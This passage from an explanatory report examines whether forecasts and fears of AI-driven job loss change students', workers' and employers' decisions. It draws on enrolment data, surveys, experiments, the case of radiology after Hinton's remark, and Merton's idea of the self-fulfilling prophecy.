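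Visas probably matter more for graduate programmes, where foreign students are much more common. New limits on federal loans to graduate students, which took effect in 2026, may matter too. Total enrolment in master's programmes fell by 3.7% that autumn. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that the number of new full-time graduate students across science, engineering and health had already dropped by about 10% a year earlier. A fall that includes health is hard to attribute to AI, so the decline among computing graduate students is weak evidence of fear of AI.

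Earlier overexpansion is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in computer science enrolment. Enrolment in computer science bachelor's programmes rose by 56% between 2018 and 2024, to 232,539 students. At the University of Michigan, declared majors more than tripled in the ten years to 2023, and nearly 1,200 students took one core course in early 2024, overwhelming the staff meant to help them. Such rapid growth could have ended without ChatGPT, as crowded classes put students off and more graduates competed for the same jobs. Departments may also have limited their intake, which would reduce enrolment even if demand stayed the same. Computing enrolment has risen and fallen like this before. But overexpansion doesn't easily explain why the fall came so soon after the peak at so many kinds of college.

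Higher interest rates and technology layoffs are the hardest causes of the fall in computing enrolment to separate from AI. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut jobs after rates began to rise in 2022. High-school students who saw the layoffs had a good reason to avoid computing even if they had never thought about AI. Enrolment did not fall until 2025, but the layoffs could still have contributed, because students need time to notice them and many had already committed to a major.

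Students near technology employers responded most to the dot-com crash. This time, the decline in computer science enrolment does not seem to centre on technology hubs. Enrolment fell less at the University of California in 2025 than it did nationally, while it fell by 17% at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. Students far from Silicon Valley may be responding to a threat they think applies everywhere. But remote work could also have spread the effect of layoffs. The California campuses also have more applicants than places, so their enrolment may be slow to reflect a drop in demand.

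AI may also have eliminated some of those jobs. If so, it caused part of the decline in enrolment through actual job losses rather than predicted ones. By 2025, students could see recent graduates struggling to find work, a difficulty also visible in the payroll data. The American figures most likely reflect a mixture of a bad job market for young programmers, the end of a boom, and a belief that AI will make things worse, but the enrolment data can't show how much each contributed. The Swiss searches are better evidence for the effect of belief alone, since they fell within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

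### Skipping college or leaving it

There is much less evidence that fear of AI keeps people out of college altogether. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) reports that enrolment has stayed steady even though Americans have become more negative about college. The number of undergraduates rose by 2.4% in autumn 2025 and by 0.6% in autumn 2026. Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse told Palmer and Knott that the change was a loss of growth, not a decline.

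Enrolment fell by 0.7% among 18-year-olds in autumn 2026, and by 0.8% among students aged 21 to 24. The fall among 18-year-olds would probably be larger if many school leavers were giving up on college because of AI. Even this small fall may have other causes, such as a change in the number of 18-year-olds or in the cost of college. But national totals would not show a few people deciding against college because of AI, especially if AI was leading others to enrol.

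In Gallup's survey, 12% of students said concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason for enrolling, and about 14% wanted to prepare for AI and other new technology. This fits the theory that people may seek more education when they think jobs that don't require it are at risk. But the survey included only students, so it missed anyone who had decided a degree was no longer worth the money. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask the same question of school leavers who did not enrol.

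Students who think about leaving mostly give reasons other than AI. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of students had considered withdrawing in the previous six months. They most often cited emotional stress and mental health, followed by cost. Worry about AI could add to stress, but these answers do not show that it did.

Anecdotes about students leaving computer science are hard to interpret. Damia Sargent, who started at the Neumont College of Computer Science in Utah in 2023, told MarketWatch that about half of her class had dropped out within roughly three quarters. The college has since removed "Computer Science" from its name. Sargent said her classmates had soured on the subject, which may have been because of AI, technology layoffs or the cost of a private college. She graduated in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and was working as a fast-food cashier while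 looking for a web development job, so the students who left early may have been right about the job market.

School pupils seem less affected than the enrolment figures might suggest. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (October 2025), a survey of attitudes to generative AI in computing education, 79% of high-school students said AI had not influenced whether they chose to study computing. The other fifth said it had, and AI might have attracted some of them to the subject. The survey came out before the steepest fall in enrolment.

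The theory also predicts that graduates who can't find work will be more likely to stay on for a master's degree. Master's enrolment has fallen instead, but the new loan limits could be hiding such an effect. Graduates who expect AI to threaten jobs at every level may also see no point in a second degree.

### A trial that follows students into work

A randomized trial could separate the effect of beliefs about AI from the effect of the job market. Chuan and colleagues (2026) registered such a trial, *Adapting to AI*, which is led from Michigan State University, in April 2026. They plan to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university and give a randomly chosen half information about AI and occupations.

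The treatment group will use an interactive chart that ranks occupations by their exposure to generative AI, and a chatbot that can discuss the research. The control group will use a similar chart that sorts the same occupations by first letter, and a chatbot that gives general career advice. Both groups will spend a few minutes thinking about careers, so any difference between them should come from the information about AI.

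Chuan and colleagues will ask students about their intended majors, the jobs they want and their expected prospects, both before and after the students see the information. They will link the answers to university records of courses, majors and graduation, and later to data on the students' jobs. The trial could therefore meet all three conditions for evidence that expected job loss changes decisions. It is due to run until 2036, and as of December 2026 they have not posted any results.

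The trial may miss modest effects. Chuan and colleagues expect to detect a difference as small as 0.072 standard deviations, but with 1,500 students in each group, a true effect of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time. For the usual 80% chance of detection, the effect would have to be about 0.10 standard deviations, unless they can use other data on the students to reduce the noise. If 10% of students would normally change major, the information would have to raise that share to about 13%. Wiswall and Zafar's experiment produced much smaller changes in students' plans, although information about AI may be more alarming than information about average salaries.

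Students in the control group will also hear about AI from friends, teachers and the news, so the trial will measure the effect of learning more about which occupations are exposed, not the overall effect of hearing about AI. The trial also uses findings by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on young workers' employment, so some students may respond to losses that have already happened to others rather than to a forecast. A student who learns that an occupation is highly exposed might take it as a warning or as a reason to train for work with AI. Chuan and colleagues should be able to tell these responses apart by comparing students' beliefs with their choices.

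## Could a forecast of AI job loss bring about what it predicts?

A false belief can change what people do in a way that makes it true. The American sociologist Merton (1948) illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton pointed out that a public prediction about people becomes part of the situation they respond to, whereas predicting a comet's return doesn't change its orbit.

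A self-fulfilling forecast comes true only because people act on it. A self-defeating forecast, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", fails because people act on it. An accurate warning would come true even if nobody heard it. The table compares the three using a forecast that AI will cut an occupation from 1,000 jobs to 700.

| Type of forecast | Jobs left if nobody had heard it | Jobs left after people heard it |
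|---|---|---|
| Accurate warning | 700 | 700 |
| Self-fulfilling | 900 | 700 |
| Self-defeating | 700 | 900 |
| Simply wrong | 900 | 900 |

Only the last column is observable. If the number of jobs falls to 700, the forecaster will seem right, and Merton noted that prophets cite such events as proof. Telling a self-fulfilling forecast from an accurate warning requires estimating what would have happened without the forecast.

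A forecast of job losses can do harm even if the jobs survive. A student may have avoided work she would have enjoyed, and a couple may have decided not to have a child because they feared for their jobs. Showing that the forecast caused job losses is much harder, because it requires evidence that the forecast changed what people believed, that those beliefs changed their choices, and that enough people chose differently to reduce employment.

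### Do forecasts change beliefs?

In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how workers respond to such forecasts. In May and June 2024 they told randomly chosen full-time workers in the United States and Japan that either 14% or 47% of current jobs "could be replaced by GenAI in the future". The workers gave their own estimates before and after reading this.

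| Average share of jobs expected to go within ten years | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast, both groups | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| After reading 14% | 29.6% | 33.7% |
| After reading 47% | 32.7% | 36.9% |

The two forecasts were 33 points apart, but the groups' beliefs ended up only about 3 points apart. The higher forecast hardly changed the average estimate, while the lower one reduced it by 3 to 4 points, so the experiment reassured people more than it frightened them. About 59% of the Japanese workers and 46% of the Americans did not change their ten-year estimate. Aoki and colleagues write that beliefs moved by 10 points for each point of difference between the forecast and a person's own estimate, but their regression results show about a tenth of a point.

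The 47% is Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of jobs that computers could in principle take over, and the 14% is the lowest of several estimates of AI exposure by Goldman Sachs economists, so neither was originally a forecast of job loss. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought respondents might misunderstand "exposed". Journalists may make the same substitution and so present exposure scores to the public as predictions of unemployment.

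Specific dates do not seem to make forecasts much more persuasive. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Americans read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that beliefs about automation risk are "stubborn".

A forecast about the whole economy may also leave someone's view of their own career unchanged, as Ladreit found in a 2022 study. In the survey by Arntz and colleagues, most Americans and Germans saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

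These experiments test a single message, and years of news could have a larger effect. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that American workers' fears of losing their jobs to AI grew between December 2024 and December 2025. Forecasts may have contributed, but many workers also started using AI that year or heard about graduates who could not find work. The average worker's 20% estimate in the survey by Hartley and colleagues looks high compared with the layoffs so far, so something has made people fearful, even if no single forecast did.

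### Do frightened workers act differently?

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in the spring of 2022. On average, the workers estimated a 35% chance that they would lose their job, or be unable to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. Among those who received no further information, the most fearful were much more likely to plan to retrain, change occupation or join a union.

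The other half of the sample learned the average risk that people in similar jobs had reported in an earlier survey. Those who found that the risk was higher than they had thought did not change their plans to retrain or switch occupation. If fear itself made people retrain, their interest in retraining should have risen. The link between fear and retraining in the first group may therefore have another cause, such as working in a declining industry, which gives people reason both to worry and to move.

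Bad news did change what workers wanted from unions and the government. Among those who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate, the stated chance of joining a union rose by about 9 points, and the average income tax rate they favoured rose by 4 points. If unions or new laws slowed the loss of jobs, a frightening forecast could become self-defeating. But they could also speed up the loss by making workers more expensive to employ.

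Golin and Rauh took their figures from other workers' guesses, but told some participants that they came from a study by expert economists. People may respond more to evidence about what the technology can do. Aoki and colleagues found that Japanese workers who came to expect more job losses became more interested in using AI at work, perhaps to avoid being replaced. American workers did not, and plans to learn about AI did not change significantly in either country. Because the forecasts changed beliefs so little, all these estimates are imprecise.

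Existing workers have more to lose by changing occupation than students who have not chosen one. The weak response in these surveys is therefore compatible with the fall in Swiss teenagers' searches for office apprenticeships after ChatGPT appeared. That response also doesn't rule out an effect on births, since stories about a bad job market lowered stated plans for children in Florence and Oslo.

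### When students avoid an occupation

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 openings a year for newly trained people. AI would reduce that to 900, but many people believe a forecast of 700, which deters so many students that only 600 finish the training. Employers are then 300 recruits short.

If a forecast of job loss deters people from entering an occupation, employers might be unable to fill 300 of its 900 openings. They might respond by raising pay. If this draws enough people back, employers fill all 900 openings again after a few years of shortage, and the forecast proves wrong. Employers might instead automate the 300 posts they can't fill. Only 600 openings would then remain, which is fewer than the forecast predicted, although there would have been 900 without the forecast.

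Whether the forecast comes true depends partly on cost. Suppose a recruit costs $60,000 a year and software that could do the same work costs $70,000. Employers would normally hire the person. They will still do so if a salary of $65,000 brings enough students back, but if it takes $80,000, the software is cheaper. It also depends on timing. Higher pay produces no extra graduates until students finish their courses, while an employer may be able to install software within months. An employer who has paid for the software and reorganised the office may keep the software even after the students return.

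Gschwendt and colleagues make a similar argument about Swiss adolescents who do not want to work with AI. They suggest that firms short of skilled recruits may invest more in automation or move work abroad, though their experiment did not test how firms would respond. Moving work abroad would also reduce jobs in Switzerland, but those losses would not be technological unemployment.

This loop probably would not complete itself often, for three reasons. In the 900 remaining posts, a person was still cheaper than software, so those posts should be the hardest to automate. Many occupations also have more applicants than places, so employers can lose some applicants and still fill every post, as Swiss firms did with their apprenticeships. And new entrants are a small part of most occupations. If careers last 40 years and 1,000 people normally join each year, the occupation employs about 40,000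 people, and losing 300 recruits a year reduces that by less than 1% annually.

Students scared away from an occupation such as computer science also usually improve the prospects of those who stay, who then have fewer competitors. This should bring some students back once the shortage becomes visible. Bank runs are so destructive because each withdrawal makes the bank less safe for everyone else, which gives them more reason to withdraw too. Fear about an occupation would reinforce itself in this way only if avoiding the field harmed the remaining students, for example because colleges closed courses or employers stopped training beginners.

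The decline in computing enrolment in the United States does not yet seem to be making forecasts of AI job loss come true. Employers have been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, so there is no general shortage of beginners to push firms towards automation. If enrolment keeps falling while demand for beginners recovers, a shortage could appear around the end of the decade.

Even if the forecast did cause the occupation to shrink, it might not cause extra unemployment, because the 300 people who avoided the occupation could be working as nurses or electricians. A forecast that the occupation's workers would be unemployed would then be wrong.

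### When employers hear the forecast

Employers could fulfil a forecast of AI job loss more directly than students could, by no longer hiring for jobs they expect AI to take over, even before AI can do them.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested this on German tax advisers who run their own practices. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they showed a random subset of them official estimates of the share of core tasks that computers could already do in related occupations. The figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

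Most employers had guessed figures below the official estimates, and those who saw the estimates raised their guesses, especially for clerks and assistants. But they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff. Brüll and colleagues also matched the practices to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements, which is stronger evidence than stated plans, and found no change in the vacancies the practices posted. The employers expected higher revenue and profits, hardly any extra wage growth, and more staff training.

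German tax practices have struggled to find clerks for years, so employers may have seen automation as a way to serve more clients with the same staff. A firm with plenty of applicants and little prospect of growth might respond differently. Among practices that already used AI regularly, the information reduced plans both to dismiss staff and to hire them. This would protect existing employees but shut out newcomers.

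### Radiology after 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would be better than these doctors at interpreting X-rays and other medical images. Radiology is a useful test of whether such forecasts deter people from entering a profession, because his remark became famous and medicine keeps good records of who trains in each specialty.

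Some medical students said that AI was putting them off radiology. In a Canadian survey of 322 students by Gong and colleagues (2019), about 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, and 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. One sixth of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because of anxiety about AI. In a British survey of 484 students by Sit and colleagues (2020), 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

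These are stated plans, and the Canadian result depends on a small number of people. More than a fifth of the respondents had radiology as their first choice, far more than in a typical medical school class, so the survey probably attracted students who were already interested in it. The British figure includes many students who would never have become radiologists anyway.

In the United States, applications for radiology residencies (the hospital posts in which doctors train as radiologists) fell in the early 2010s, when new radiologists struggled to find jobs, but recovered in the years after Hinton's remark. In 2025, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The number of places reflects hospitals' demand for trainees rather than students' interest, but programmes have had little trouble filling them.

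Demand for radiologists also grew. Mousa put their average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, although consumer prices also rose by about a third. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

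If hospitals had taken his advice, they would have made the shortage worse. An American radiology residency takes four years after a first year of general training, so a hospital that stopped admitting residents in 2017 would have produced no new radiologists from 2021, just as demand for scans was growing. The forecast would have fulfilled itself only if hospitals could then have automated the unfilled posts. AI could detect particular problems in images, but radiologists also decide which scans to do, combine results with a patient's history and take legal responsibility for the report. Brüll and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, which suggests that a more accurate program doesn't easily lead to better diagnoses.

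Radiology is a weak test of the training loop. The job pays extremely well and more doctors want training places than can have them, so others could replace any students whom Hinton put off. The law also prevents hospitals from simply replacing a missing doctor with software, whereas a technology company that can't find junior programmers faces no such rule. The growth in demand up to 2025 also doesn't show how more capable AI will affect radiologists in the 2030s.

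### Fewer births and more machines

If fear of AI reduced births, it could encourage automation much later by making workers scarce. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, writes the number of retired people per worker as

ψ = γ / n

Here γ is the share of workers who live to retire, and n is the number of children each worker had in the previous generation. If 60% live to retire, there are 0.6 retired people for every worker when each worker has one child on average, and 0.75 when each has 0.8. Lower fertility leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to buy machines.

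Some evidence supports this link. Wabenga Yango cites Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), who found that the countries with the most old people relative to workers also have the most robots per worker. Large car industries, which use many robots, could explain part of this, since several ageing countries have them, including Germany and Japan.

Automation could increase without raising unemployment. Suppose a town has 100 workers and 95 jobs, so 5 people are out of work. A generation later it has 80 workers, and employers have automated until 78 jobs remain. The number of jobs has fallen by 18%, but only 2 people are unemployed. Employers may also have to pay more to attract scarce workers. The husband in the Reddit post feared that his child would find no work. If many couples chose not to have children for that reason, the children of other couples would face less competition for jobs.

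Higher pay is not guaranteed, because cheap machines could limit what employers offer. In Wabenga Yango's model, better AI raises wages and slightly raises births as long as it mostly makes workers more productive. If AI replaces workers easily enough, both effects reverse. Wabenga Yango considers this reversal implausible because machines would have to replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come largely from earlier technology, and AI that can do a whole job may replace workers much more easily. Births in the model respond to productivity and income, not to fear of future job loss.

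Forecasts of heavy job losses by 2030 or 2035 cannot come true by causing couples to have fewer children, because a child they decided not to have in 2027 would have started work around 2047 or later.

### When worried people spend less

If people spend less because they fear losing their jobs, employment could fall within months. If a fifth of households cut their spending by 5%, total household spending would fall by 1%. Shops and restaurants would earn less, some would dismiss staff, and those dismissals would give other households a reason to spend less. Unlike a cautious choice of what to study, a cut in spending makes other people's jobs less safe, much as each withdrawal in a bank run makes the remaining deposits less safe.

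Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, suggests that fear of displacement could make people more cautious in this way. The experiment it helped Aoki and colleagues run measured participants' economic outlook rather than their own spending, and the results were mixed. Japanese workers who came to expect more job losses also expected higher inflation, which Aoki and colleagues tentatively attribute to a boom in AI investment. American graduates expected less business investment over the next year, but there was some sign that people without degrees expected more in the longer run.

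In the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), Cooper, Chapleau and Hagler found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI expected to save less than others did. Men and workers over 45 were especially likely to expect this. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people usually save more when they might lose income.

When people save a smaller share of their income, their spending can rise or fall. A household earning $60,000 that saves 10% spends $54,000. If it saves 8% of the same income, its spending rises to $55,200. But if it expects to earn only $50,000 and save 8% of that, its expected spending falls to $46,000. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* reports that trouble affording things in 2025 strengthened the link between worry and lower saving. Some of these workers may have had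 nothing left to save.

The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that fear of AI is making people hoard money, though it measured expectations and can't show whether fear caused them. Economists could test the idea more firmly by randomly changing how uncertain people are about AI and then tracking what they buy, as they have done with forecasts of economic growth.

If cautious spending caused a recession, people might well blame AI. Total employment would have fallen as forecast, but software would not have replaced the workers who lost their jobs. A central bank could respond by cutting interest rates, and the jobs could return when spending recovered. Firms might use the downturn to automate, though, and then some of the jobs would not come back.

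### The dispute over public warnings

The main argument against dramatic warnings is that they may turn people away from training that society needs, as the radiology surveys illustrate. Aoki and colleagues add that policymakers should not dismiss extreme predictions as hype, because even a prediction with almost no chance of coming true can affect how people see the economy and what they do.

But withholding a warning can also do harm. Typesetting was a common apprenticeship in Switzerland until technology turned it into a niche occupation. A teenager who began that training just before the change would have wanted a warning. Warnings can also prompt useful preparation. After learning how much of their work computers could do, the German tax practices planned more training without cutting their hiring. Brüll and colleagues also cite a study by Lergetporer and others (2023), in which workers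 underestimated how much of their work machines could do and changed their training plans once they knew.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how likely the forecast is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a warning leads students to avoid a course. If AI would have taken the jobs anyway, each student saves $100,000 in fees and lost wages. If the jobs would have survived, each gives up a career worth $50,000 more than the alternative. Ignoring effects on anyone else, the warning does more good than harm if the chance that AI would have taken the jobs is above one in three. If the career was worth $200,000 more, the chance would have to be above two in three. It would have to be higher still for doctors, because patients also suffer when too few people train.

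A warning about job loss should be judged by the probability that the jobs would have disappeared without it. Otherwise, if a warning scared students away and this led employers to automate, the forecaster could cite the lost jobs as a reason for having given it.

Reassuring people can also be a mistake. Arntz and colleagues found that scientific information about automation reduced people's concerns. According to Golin and Rauh, that information put the overall effect on employment at roughly zero. Such a message may be accurate for the country as a whole and still mislead an 18-year-old, because new jobs for care workers do not help someone who has just trained as a bookkeeper.

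Merton doubted that information alone could break a self-fulfilling prophecy. He argued that deposit insurance stopped bank runs by removing the reason to panic. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the years around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because many weak banks had already closed and the economy recovered.

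The nearest equivalent for students would be an easy way to change direction, such as credits that count towards another degree or paid retraining for people whose occupation shrinks. Students with that protection could risk a course that might become obsolete, so fewer would act on a false warning and it would do less harm. Gschwendt and colleagues found that adolescents were more willing to work with AI in occupations where employers encouraged continuing education. This is modest evidence that offering further training can make an uncertain occupation more attractive.

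Forecasters could also make their warnings less likely to mislead. Students can learn almost nothing about which course to take from a statement that 47% of jobs could go, with no date and no distinction between tasks and jobs. Forecasters would do better to name the occupation and the period, give a range, and state how many people they assume will train. In the example of the 1,000 openings, they could say that about 900 will remain if enrolment holds up, and that employers may automate more of them if enrolment falls by a third. Students would then know that a shortage of recruits could raise pay as well as destroy jobs.
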